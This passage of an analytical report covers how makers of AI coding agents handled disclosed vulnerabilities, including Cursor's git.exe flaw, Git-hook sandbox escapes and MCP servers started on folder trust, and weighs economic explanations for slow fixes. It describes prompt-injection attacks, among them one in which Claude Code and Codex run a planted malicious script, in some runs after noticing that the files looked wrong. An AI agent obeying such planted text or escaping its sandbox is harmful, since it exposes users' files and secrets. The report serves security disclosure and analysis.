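According to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, Cursor first told the news site Dark Reading "we are addressing this" and promised to get back to Mindgard. It then posted a fuller statement on its forum, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, saying the report was out of scope for its bug bounty. Under Cursor's "shared responsibility model", customers decide which code repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring in. Cursor generally doesn't accept reports of attacks that need something malicious to be there already.

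It added that the practical risk was small because the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder with a malicious file named exactly git.exe at the top level. The limit to Windows does reduce the risk, but the file name requirement offers much less protection because the attacker chooses the name.

Cursor also pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode where projects can't run code automatically. Companies can enforce it on all their machines. Cursor did accept blame for its silence, writing that "we did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

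Mindgard replied that customers can share responsibility only if the software shows them the decision they are supposed to make. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to review a change or investigate a bug, and they expect only to read the code. Cursor did not warn them that opening the folder would also run it.

Mindgard also found Workspace Trust a poor substitute for a fix. The setting is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for. Once a user trusts a project, the protection ends. Mindgard doubted that the setting would have stopped this attack, because Cursor looks for Git while a project is still loading. It reported no test of this, although it had what it needed to run one.

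Mindgard's best point is that a bounty's scope decides only who gets paid. A company can refuse to pay for a report and still repair the flaw, as Cursor later did. Shared responsibility is also easier to defend for prompt injection, because the maker can't fully prevent it and customers can greatly reduce the risk by choosing what the agent reads. Cursor could fix this flaw completely with no downside for users, while customers would have had to check every project for a file they had no reason to suspect.

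### Which version was safe?

VulnCheck, not Cursor, issued a CVE for the flaw, three days after publication. The record for CVE-2026-63093, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path and scores it 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. VulnCheck counted opening the project as user interaction. Mindgard described the same attack as needing no interaction, which would have raised the score to 9.8.

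The record was of limited use for finding vulnerable computers. After VulnCheck's last update, on 28 July, it listed only the version Mindgard had tested, 3.2.16, and did not include a repaired version. A scanner looking for that exact number would have missed computers running any later vulnerable version.

One customer wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a post on Cursor's forum, that their security team had paused the use of Cursor after Mindgard's publication. Press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying that the company had dealt with the issue on 13 July. Most security reviews don't accept a news article as proof, and the customer could find no advisory or changelog entry to confirm the spokesperson's statement.

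Cursor's staff answered with a link to the statement. The customer then asked whether the code had also changed, because their test on a recent version suggested that a planted git.exe no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust off.

Press reports also conflicted. The Hacker News said at the time of Mindgard's disclosure that there was no patch. Two weeks later, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that Cursor had silently fixed the flaw just before Mindgard published.

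In August Cursor updated its statement. The editor now finds Git on its own, runs it from a verified full path and rejects any copy in the open folder. This is essentially the fix other makers had used. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

Version 3.13.25 didn't exist on 13 July. According to the release tracker Tech Dev Notes (2026), the stable version was 3.11.25 on 15 July, the stable and latest versions were both 3.13.21 on 27 July, and the stable version was 3.15.19 by 13 August. Version 3.13.25 therefore probably came out 13 to 30 days after publication, and the announcement followed publication by 18 to 48 days.

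Cursor may have made a smaller change in July that stopped Mindgard's demonstration, then rebuilt the search for Git properly. This would fit the customer's test, but Cursor's update doesn't mention an earlier change. Customers who relied on the press reports could have stayed on a version that Cursor no longer recommended.

Publication probably hastened the repair. Seven months of private messages had led to no visible change, and a complete fix arrived within about a month of publication. Even a change on 13 July would have come after Mindgard told HackerOne that it planned to publish. But for at least 13 days, attackers could read how the flaw worked while customers had no version that Cursor said was fixed.

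As stopgaps, Mindgard suggested that administrators stop Windows from running git.exe out of project folders and that other users open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. In its 17 July assessment in the CVE record, CISA noted a public demonstration of the flaw but no attacks.

### Two other reports to Cursor

Cursor had handled a different repository flaw much better that winter. Its agent runs commands in a sandbox, but the agent could write to a project's Git settings, including hooks, which are small programs that Git runs automatically at certain moments. According to the official description in CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a prompt injection could make the agent write a hook that Git would later run outside the sandbox.

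The security firm Novee described another route in Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*. The attacker hides a second repository inside the project. That repository already contains a hook, which the agent triggers by running a routine Git command.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5. The CVE appeared on 13 February 2026, and GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) links it to an advisory from Cursor. Novee waited until 28 April to publish the details, which gave users 74 days to update.

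Three days after that CVE appeared, Mindgard asked Cursor for an update on the git.exe flaw and got no reply. Cursor clearly had people who could fix a repository flaw and write an advisory. Novee's attack also began with a malicious repository that the customer had chosen to open, so shared responsibility would have been an equally good reason to reject Novee's report.

One difference is that Novee's attack broke out of a sandbox, a protection Cursor had promised. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2025, when they repaired broken protections but rejected reports of risks they had already documented. The failed invitation may matter just as much, because it set back Mindgard's report at the start for a reason unrelated to its content.

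Manifold, which had found flaws in Claude for Chrome, got a mixture of both treatments when it reported a flaw in Cursor. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a fresh copy of a project, which keeps its changes away from the developer's own files. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that while preparing this copy, the agent ran a set-up command from a file in the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. The command ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched the sandbox on.

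Manifold reported this on 20 July, six days after Mindgard's publication. On 23 July, Cursor shipped a fix that made the command wait for the user's answer. On 29 July, it closed the report as informative, reasoning that the user had to open an attacker's project and that Manifold hadn't shown a way round Workspace Trust. Cursor published no advisory and left the fix out of its July changelog. The sandbox problem remained when Manifold published on 10 August.

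Cursor repaired the flaw in three days, which shows how fast it could work that summer. Its reasons for closing the report are not very convincing. In 2025 it had fixed another flaw that required the user to open an attacker's project, and that flaw received a CVE with a score of 8.8. Cursor also had little reason to move the command after the trust question if running it earlier had no security impact. Users who hadn't updated had no way to learn from Cursor that they should.

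### Before the user has agreed to anything

Other makers of coding agents also ask users whether they trust a folder. They broadly agree that nothing in a project should run before the user answers, but several have had trouble preventing it.

In September 2026 Manifold published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven command-line agents. A project's Git settings can make Git run a command whenever it checks which files have changed. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents run these checks in the background, some of them as soon as they start, so the command can run before the user has approved anything. An ordinary download with Git doesn't include these settings, so the attacker has to deliver the project another way, such as in an archive or on a shared drive. This makes the attack less practical than one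 that works through any copy of a project.

The makers of goose and Cursor had shipped fixes by the time Manifold published. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable when Manifold retested them on 1 September. Anthropic had fixed one route of attack in Claude Code but not another. In November 2025 it had changed the start-up sequence so that Git no longer ran before the trust question, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026. Microsoft had already dealt with the same kind of flaw in its editor, Visual Studio Code, under a CVE from 2021.

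OpenAI took a different approach from Cursor. It published three CVEs for this weakness in Codex, credited three unrelated research groups, and listed the affected and repaired versions for each edition of the product. In one record, it stated that the attacker's code could read, change or delete the user's files. OpenAI thus treated a malicious project's ability to run code without approval as a flaw in Codex, and its customers could check whether they had the repaired version.

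### What a "yes" permits

The makers disagree about how much a user accepts by trusting a folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, tested four command-line agents with a project that defined its own MCP server. All four started the server as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder, without any action by the model. A malicious server could read any passwords and files on the computer that the user could read.

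The agents differed in what they told the user first:

| Agent | Warns about MCP servers | Lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Claude Code's trust dialog was more informative before version 2.1. It warned that a project's MCP settings could run code and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. The newer question is "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a note that Claude will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Because the note mentions executing files, Adversa's complaint that the dialog no longer mentions running code isn't quite right. But "here" suggests that the permission is limited to the folder, when an MCP server's access extends beyond it.

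Anthropic reviewed the report and declined it as outside its threat model, arguing that a user who trusts a folder consents to all the settings in it. In 2025 it had fixed a flaw that let MCP servers start before the user answered the trust prompt, because the user had not yet consented, but it considered a server that starts after the user agrees to be covered by that consent.

This rule is clear and stricter than Cursor's. The git.exe flaw would have counted as a vulnerability under Anthropic's standard, because Cursor ran the program without asking anything. The rule's weakness is that it depends heavily on one vague question with "yes" already selected.

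Anthropic is more careful elsewhere in Claude Code. If a project's settings try to switch off permission requests, a red warning appears with "No, exit" preselected. Adversa considers an MCP server more dangerous than that setting, because the server can run any program the project supplies without waiting for Claude to act. Anthropic answered that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. Still, Google's Gemini CLI had already listed the servers, which showed that doing so was practical.

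Consent is also no defence when companies run Claude Code automatically on proposed changes to a project, because in that mode it skips the trust question. Adversa added a malicious MCP server to its own test project, and the server sent out a planted secret within seconds of the run starting. Anthropic's reply, as Adversa relays it, concerns only users who see the question.

Adversa didn't report its findings separately to the makers of the other three agents. It tested them after Anthropic had replied, and concluded that "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". Its adviser Serge Malenkovich also told SecurityWeek that the behaviour was a convention shared by such tools. That is a weak reason for not writing to the makers, because each controls its own dialog. GitHub could have added a warning to Copilot without waiting for anyone else. The lack of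 an answer from those companies is therefore not evidence of how they would have responded to a report.

### Asking an agent whether a project is safe

Asking users whether they trust a project is little help when they are trying to find out whether it deserves trust. In mid-2026 the AI Now Institute published an attack called Friendly Fire on agents that were checking whether a project could be trusted. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a freely available library for looking up locations, and added a malicious program. They also added a note to its documentation recommending a script that supposedly checked for security problems but actually started the malicious program.

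They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to perform security testing on the library. Both agents read the documentation, judged the script useful and safe, and ran it. The researchers had included harmless source code that appeared to match the malicious program, so that an agent inspecting the program would think it was safe. The researchers needed no special settings or MCP server.

Both agents were in modes that let a classifier approve commands on the user's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes as a safer alternative to turning off all approvals, and the modes suit long reviews that would otherwise stop repeatedly for permission. The researchers built the attack only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked on two other Claude models and on GPT-5.5.

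In some runs Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but they ran the program anyway. AI Now reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate, so the study doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

AI Now told both companies about the attack and offered to help them reproduce it, even though their disclosure policies didn't cover it. AI Now reports no answer from either company. The published demonstration uses a harmless program in place of the malicious one.

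Cursor's version of shared responsibility fits this case especially poorly. The customer chose to bring in an untrusted repository, but only to have the agent examine it, a use that Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise. The makers also face a harder problem than Cursor did with git.exe, because an agent that tests software often has to run some of it, and no simple check distinguishes a helpful script from a harmful one.

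AI Now advises against letting an agent read untrusted material if the agent can run code or reach sensitive systems. That would rule out most of a security reviewer's job. Running the agent on a disposable machine with no passwords or keys would be a less drastic precaution. AI Now doesn't consider a sandbox sufficient, because researchers have found ways out of Claude Code's. However, its own attack ran the program without attempting to escape a sandbox.

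## Does competition explain the record?

Cursor released more than 70 versions while Mindgard waited for an answer. Competition may explain some of the decisions in which AI companies neglect security, but not others, since a company may launch an agent early for one reason and ignore a report about it for another. Economists have studied both decisions in ordinary software for more than twenty years, and their reasoning makes the claim about competition precise enough to check against the cases.

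### When releasing early pays

Suppose a company has an agent with a known weakness and must decide whether to release it now or hold it back until it is safer. Waiting would cost the company some profit, *G*. Releasing now creates a chance, *p*, of a serious attack that does total damage *L*. The company bears only a share of that damage, *s*, through compensation, lost customers and repair work. It releases the agent now if

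*G* > *s* × *p* × *L*

Suppose an attack would do $60 million in damage and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The expected damage is $12 million. A company that bears a quarter of the damage expects to lose $3 million. The other $9 million falls on its customers and on the people whose data those customers hold.

A company without rivals might lose only 2 by waiting, because most of its customers will still be there when it launches. That is less than the likely damage of 3 from releasing the agent with the weakness, so the company waits. A company with a rival might lose 10 by waiting, because customers would sign up with the rival and stay there. It releases the agent, even though the weakness and the likely damage are the same.

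Most of that 10 isn't a loss to society, because the customers who go to the rival still get an agent. But if the rival's agent is just as insecure, the first company's waiting doesn't make those customers any safer. A company in a race can fairly say that it would protect very few people if it were the only one to wait.

Customers could change the result by leaving after an attack. If enough would leave that the company bore 90 per cent of the damage, it would expect to lose 10.8 and would wait despite the rival. It would wait whenever *s*, its share of the damage, exceeded 0.83. This condition is hard to meet because customers would have to notice the attack, trace it to the agent and have a safer product to switch to. An attacker who steals a key through a pull request and then deletes the comment may leave no visible sign of the attack.

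All this assumes that waiting removes the danger, which nobody can promise with prompt injection. If a delay only lowers the chance of an attack from 20 to 15 per cent, waiting saves the company a quarter of 5 per cent of 60, or 0.75, so even a company without rivals would release the agent.

| Situation | Profit lost by waiting | Company's expected loss avoided by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
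| No rival, waiting removes the danger | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| Rival, waiting removes the danger | 10 | 3 | Release |
| Rival, customers punish insecurity | 10 | 10.8 | Wait |
| No rival, waiting helps only a little | 2 | 0.75 | Release |
| Rival, customers punish insecurity, waiting helps only a little | 10 | 2.7 | Release |

The last two rows make it harder to blame competition for early releases. A company that expects little benefit from a delay has a reason to release now whether or not it has rivals. It can still reduce the possible damage, for example by keeping the agent logged out of the user's accounts, but the agent can then do less, so the company may still lose customers.

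### When repairing a reported flaw pays

After a researcher reports a flaw, the company likewise compares the cost of the repair with the loss it expects to avoid. Suppose again that an attack would do 60 in damage and that a repair costs 1, mostly in engineers' time and postponed features. While only the researcher knows about the flaw, the chance of an attack might be 2 per cent. The company might bear a tenth of the damage, since customers wouldn't know that it had ignored a warning. Its expected loss is 0.12, so it puts the repair off.

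Publication raises both *p* and *s*. Attackers now have the method, so the chance of an attack might be 30 per cent. Customers know about the warning, so the company might bear half the damage. Its expected loss rises to 9, and it makes the repair. But the expected damage to everyone also rises, from 1.2 to 18, and stays there until the repair is made. A fixed deadline is meant to secure the repair without this added damage, because a company that expects to lose 9 after day 90 has good reason to spend 1 before then.

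Notion repaired its assistant on the day PromptArmor published, which fits well with the idea that disclosure deadlines prompt repairs. Cursor's complete repair also followed publication. Devin fits badly, because Rehberger's later list of repairs gave no date for it, even after three public posts. A deadline works only if the company reads the reports it receives and cares about publicity.

The chance of an attack before a flaw is made public may also be higher than companies assume. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on security research, cites an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held flaws each year. It also describes a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers were trying to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

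A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Willison (2026) relayed an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, someone was testing his website for the flaw it fixed. Lbath and colleagues, however, found no general increase in the speed of attacks. Among flaws that entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of getting a CVE record, the median time from record to catalogue entry was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

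Competition gives makers a reason to avoid some repairs, but also a reason to fix flaws quickly. Anthropic could remove four commands from Claude Code's list without annoying anyone, but a maker that asks for approval before every web request may lose users to a less cautious rival. But customers with several products to choose from can also leave a maker that repairs its flaws slowly. Reasoning alone can't show which effect is larger.

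### Who pays when security fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which did much to interest economists in the subject, Anderson argued that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology. His opening example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, for whom it was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

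The value of *s* was high in America and low in the other three countries. A company whose agent leaks an employer's files is more like the British bank, especially if its documentation told customers to keep sensitive data away from the agent. Hosting the agent may shift some of the burden back to the company. *Patching the Cloud*, a theoretical study of release dates, notes that a company that hosts its software as a service bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves.

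Anderson also explained why *G* can be so large. Software is often worth more to each user when others use it too, costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and is hard to replace. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so getting in early matters a great deal. He called the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many of these markets.

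Releasing an agent first may not win lasting customers. A subscriber can cancel one agent and try another the same afternoon, and Anthropic's three-month lead over OpenAI's Operator doesn't seem to have won it the market. Switching is harder, though, for a business that has connected an agent to its other systems. AI companies also base their decisions on their estimate of *G*, the gain from releasing first, and that estimate may be too high.

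His observation about platforms fits MCP better. A platform's maker needs other developers to build on it, and tends to leave out compulsory security because it makes their work harder. Anthropic left application developers to check commands, which made MCP easy to adopt.

Buyers also have trouble rewarding a safer product because they can't tell which one is safer. Anderson borrows the example of a used car market where 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay $3,000 for a car that may be bad, so owners of good cars stop selling and only the bad ones remain. Anthropic publishes attack rates for its browser agent, which should help, but customers can't compare them with a rival's unless both companies run the same test.

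Anderson also calculates the value of repairing flaws one at a time. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds 10,000, so there is only a 1 per cent chance that they include the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which doesn't follow from his other figures.) A defender does much better with a single change that removes many bugs. For an agent, that means blocking a route by which data can leave, rather than a particular malicious sentence.

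### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the release decision mathematically. A company pays once to develop a patch and can copy it to any number of customers for almost nothing. The cost of a repair per customer therefore falls as the market grows, which gives the company a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later. A carmaker doesn't have this advantage because it must repair each car separately.

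With a competitor added to the model, the company whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and its product starts out with more bugs. The company makes up for the bugs by investing more in patches and letting customers use the product sooner.

This supports part of the case against competition. But in the model, a monopolist also releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because customers go without something useful in the meantime. The 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* kept this conclusion. Delaying a release to make a product safer can therefore be a mistake for society as well as for the company.

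The model's results come from assumptions, not data, and its assumption that a company can repair a product by spending enough on patches fits agents poorly. If each patch for prompt injection closes only one route of attack, customers who accept an early release may never get the better product that was supposed to compensate them.

### Do rivals speed up repairs?

Data on ordinary software suggest that competition makes repairs faster. Several companies' products often have the same flaw, for example because they share some code. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) compared how long companies took to release a patch depending on how many other companies had the flaw and whether those companies were competitors.

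An earlier version of *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) separated two effects. When several companies share a flaw, the first to patch reveals it to attackers, and this threat led companies to patch about 24 days sooner. If the companies sell similar products, customers can also see which is slowest, and this led companies to patch 52 days sooner on average. Companies with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10 per cent of extra sales. The published version again found that companies patched sooner both when they shared a flaw with rivals and when they shared it with companies in other markets.

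*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found the reverse among web browsers, whose makers released patches about 5 days earlier when they had one competitor fewer. The benefit of having fewer competitors shrank when one maker dominated the market. Jo measured the days from private report to patch in 586 cases where a maker had patched a browser flaw between 2007 and 2016. She allowed for the flaw's severity and type, the software's age, public disclosure and the trend over time.

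Her explanation starts from the fact that browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality. In her model, each of *n* equal companies chooses a level of security *q*:

*q* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*]

*B* is the share of users who will never switch, *a* is the revenue from each user and *φ* reflects the cost of security. The middle fraction is 1/4 with two companies and 3/16 with four, so each company's security falls by about 13 per cent, because a company in a crowded market gains fewer users from each improvement. A monopolist in the model has no reason to invest in security, because better security attracts no new users. Some competition therefore improves security in this model, but adding more competitors doesn't improve it further.

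Jo's result comes from a narrow sample, since about three quarters of the cases concern Internet Explorer. A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), covers 2009 to 2018 and reaches a similar conclusion. Jo measured competition by counting the companies in a market, whereas Arora and colleagues counted the companies with the same flaw, which is a much more direct form of pressure.

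Jo left out unpatched flaws. This seriously limits how well the findings apply to AI companies, because the most troubling cases are the reports those companies didn't answer.

Arora and colleagues studied flaws shared by several companies' products. Agents have shared flaws too, and competitive pressure has worked unevenly on their makers. Some had fixed the Git settings flaws by the time Manifold published them, and others hadn't. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cursor all defended the way MCP starts local programs. Customers can punish the slowest company only if another company fixes the flaw first.

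### Testimony about release dates

The clearest report of competition changing an AI company's release date concerns a model, not an agent. On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to Fortune (2025), which cited The Information, he wanted more resources for ChatGPT because of growing pressure from Google and other competitors. Later that week, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, published by The Verge, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the date forward because of competitors. OpenAI didn't respond to The Verge in time for publication.

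In the same memo, Altman told staff to delay progress on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* reported both this delay and the faster model release. A rival's success can therefore lead a company to delay work on agents as well as rush it. None of these reports mentions whether the delay also affected security work on the agents OpenAI was already selling, which could have left customers waiting longer for fixes.

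There is less testimony about agents themselves. Zaremba criticised Anthropic's release under his own name, unnamed OpenAI staff reportedly blamed prompt injection for Operator's delay, and former employees accused OpenAI of putting fast releases ahead of safety. The accounts from Zaremba and the unnamed staff suggest that OpenAI held back when a rival didn't. The former employees' accusation supports the idea of a race, but it was general, and they didn't claim that a particular launch led OpenAI to release a particular agent sooner.

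Launch dates can be read as evidence for or against competition as the explanation. Four companies released browser agents within seven months, which looks like a race. But Google, which had the most to lose in browsers, came last and added safeguards that the others lacked. The dates are consistent with Google being slower because it was careful, because it was large, or because its existing users gave it less reason to fear a delay.

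### Getting used to the risk

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, gives Rehberger's own explanation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for people gradually coming to treat a departure from the rules as normal. Rehberger's example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had data showing that a part eroded in colder weather, but earlier flights had succeeded, so the organisation kept explaining the warning away until the shuttle was destroyed.

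He thinks AI companies are doing something similar when they let a model's output trigger important actions without checking it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so a team's temporary shortcut becomes standard practice. Companies and their customers then mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

In the release model, this means lowering *p* after every quiet month. That is unwise, because an agent with a 20 per cent chance of a serious attack each year will still have three quiet years in a row about half the time. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) said he had worried about this for a while. He asked "is anyone going to care?" if there is no headline-making case in which prompt injection caused real economic harm.

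Rehberger adds that competitive pressure and a drive to be first make the drift worse. This is an informed inference, since he has reported flaws to most of these companies and seen their products and replies, but he has no view of their internal meetings. His essay quotes no manager who relaxed a rule because of a rival. The Challenger disaster happened at a government agency, which suggests that organisations can drift this way without competing for customers.

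The comparison is imperfect because AI companies still recognize the danger. OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection unsolved the day after Atlas came out, and Anthropic measures how often attacks succeed. Rehberger considers selling the product with such a warning to be the drift itself. But the companies may equally have decided deliberately that the benefits outweigh the risk, in which case better information about *p* might not change their decision. Drift seems to better describe users who approve each request without reading it.

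### Four other explanations

Other causes could have produced the same record. They can be told apart to some extent, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies release sooner when rivals launch, and avoid repairs that make a product less convenient | Wide default permissions in coding agents | Cline, which left a cheap repair undone; Google, which released its browser agent last |
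| No complete fix exists | Companies release with or without rivals, block single routes and leave the weakness itself | Operator; Gemini CLI Action | Cursor's git.exe flaw; Cline's images |
| Reports have multiplied | Replies and repairs slow down as the number of reports rises | Google's freeze on open-source reports | Devin and Windsurf, both in 2025 |
| Young firms lack procedures | Small companies lose or ignore reports of every kind | Cline; Windsurf; Cursor's failed invitation | Google's hidden text flaw |
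| The parties disagree about responsibility | Companies answer, give a reason for refusing and keep refusing after publication | MCP's stdio; Claude Desktop Extensions | Devin, whose maker gave no reason |

**The lack of a complete fix** explains much of what companies released and why so many repairs were narrow. The best evidence that it has an effect even without commercial pressure comes from the email programs that Wu and colleagues tested. Most of them acted on a mailbox without asking the user, though many were probably small projects with little money at stake. Their developers may have found this the easiest way to build a useful assistant.

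This explanation doesn't account at all for the git.exe flaw, which had a complete and well-known fix. It also doesn't excuse companies from taking easy precautions, such as the warnings Rehberger suggested to Cognition.

Missing procedures explain companies' silence better than any other cause, as with Cline's unread reports and Mindgard's lost invitation. Arora and colleagues found that companies with larger sales patched faster, which fits this explanation because those companies had more staff. But they also had more customers to lose, which could explain the faster patches too.

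Google and OpenAI were large companies with security teams and bug bounties, yet they left the hidden text problem and the gap in ChatGPT's image filter open for many months. These delays look more like the result of decisions about priorities than of reports getting lost.

When a company quickly declined to fix a reported flaw, the natural explanation is that it disagreed about who was responsible. Anthropic gave reasons for leaving stdio and Claude Desktop Extensions unchanged, and it kept its main position after the findings were published.

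In the release model, this is an argument about *s*. A company that persuades customers to accept responsibility for what an agent reads reduces its own share of any loss. It may sincerely believe that customers are better placed to judge, and sometimes they are. But the belief is also profitable, so cases such as Cursor's deserve a close look. Cursor first said the customer was responsible, then repaired the flaw itself.

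### Did the flood of reports slow repairs?

**The number of reports** is the explanation with the most data. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total almost quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

If that flood had overwhelmed companies in general, repair times should have grown, but they mostly hadn't. Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to repair flaws that outsiders reported from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It took 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

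Chrome has an unusually well-funded security team, so Lbath and colleagues also looked at 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which cover many companies. The median repair time was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, well over the programme's 120-day limit. This may be the start of a change, but the quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 repaired flaws, too few to be sure.

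These medians cover only repaired flaws, so they would stay the same if a company repaired its usual number in the usual time but left a growing number unrepaired. Lbath and colleagues therefore also compared how many reports led to a repair.

| How the report arrived | Programme | Reports | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by hand | Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Selected by hand | Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws | 87 | 94% |
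| Selected by hand | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, an automatic tester for Linux, 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| In bulk | Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers repaired far fewer of the flaws that were reported in bulk. The programmes differ in how serious their reported flaws are and how long maintainers have had to repair them, so bulk reporting isn't the only possible cause. The syzbot figures also come from before AI models were finding many flaws, so large batches of reported flaws were going unrepaired even then.

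The change affects small projects most. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. His project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters of that month's reports contained something that needed attention. He also waited three to four weeks for GitHub to assign a CVE, which used to take two or three days.

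The quality of reports has varied as much as the number. Lbath and colleagues cite Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl. In 2025 he found most of the reports he received invalid, with about 5 per cent confirmed. By October 2026 he described a high volume of good ones. A good report can take more time to handle than a bad one, because somebody has to write and test a repair.

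The dates rule out a surge in reports as the main cause of the worst cases in the record. Rehberger wrote to the makers of Devin, Windsurf and Cline between April and June 2025, and Mindgard wrote to Cursor in December 2025, all before the rise in CVE records. Stenberg's complaint shows that junk reports were already a burden in mid-2025, and CVE counts don't include them, so companies may have had longer queues than the records suggest. But none of these makers gave a long queue as its reason, and a long queue wouldn't explain why Cursor left a report unaddressed for months after HackerOne had reproduced the attack.

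An overload of reports is a more convincing explanation for the restrictions of 2026, such as Apple's cap and Google's freeze. It may also have contributed to Anthropic's habit of closing new reports as duplicates, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer would mark a flaw as resolved when the code hasn't changed.

### Same rivals, different outcomes

The most useful comparisons are between reports to the same company, because its rivals hardly change from one month to the next. Cursor fixed and announced the Git hooks flaw in the same winter that it left the git.exe flaw open, so any pressure from other coding tools was the same in both cases.

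Comparing rivals with the same flaw leads to a similar result. Sourcegraph fixed its image leak and Cline didn't, although neither had much reason to fear losing customers over a fix.

These pairs don't show that competition is harmless. Competition could lower security standards at every company without explaining why one report fared better than another. Testing this would require an agent maker with no rivals, or a market in which a rival suddenly appeared or disappeared, and neither has existed so far. Jo's browsers and the shared flaws described by Arora and colleagues are the closest substitutes for such a test, but they give conflicting evidence.

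Competition most plausibly affected what agents are allowed to do by default. A coding agent that asks for approval at every step is safer but more annoying than one that doesn't, and a company gains little by being the only one to add those interruptions. This is consistent with the wide permissions in so many products, and with competing companies defending MCP's behaviour in similar ways. It is an inference from the products, since the companies themselves cite convenience and the user's choice.

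The causes can also reinforce each other. A young company that fears being overtaken may hire another product engineer before it hires anyone to read security reports, and its failure to answer them then looks like poor organisation. A company may insist more firmly that the customer is responsible because taking responsibility itself would mean a slower product than its rival's. In the case of the two reports to Cursor, competition could have left the company with too few people handling reports, while a failed invitation determined which one it handled badly. Staffing records from before and after a rival's launch could test whether competition had that effect, but Cursor hasn't published any.

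## 2026: rules that would bind every competitor

A rule that makes every company wait removes most of the cost of waiting, because no rival can ship first. In the release model's example, that cost would drop from $10 million to about $2 million, which is less than the $3 million the company saves by waiting.

Liability gives a company more to gain by waiting, even though a rival can still ship, because a company that must compensate people bears more of the damage its product causes.

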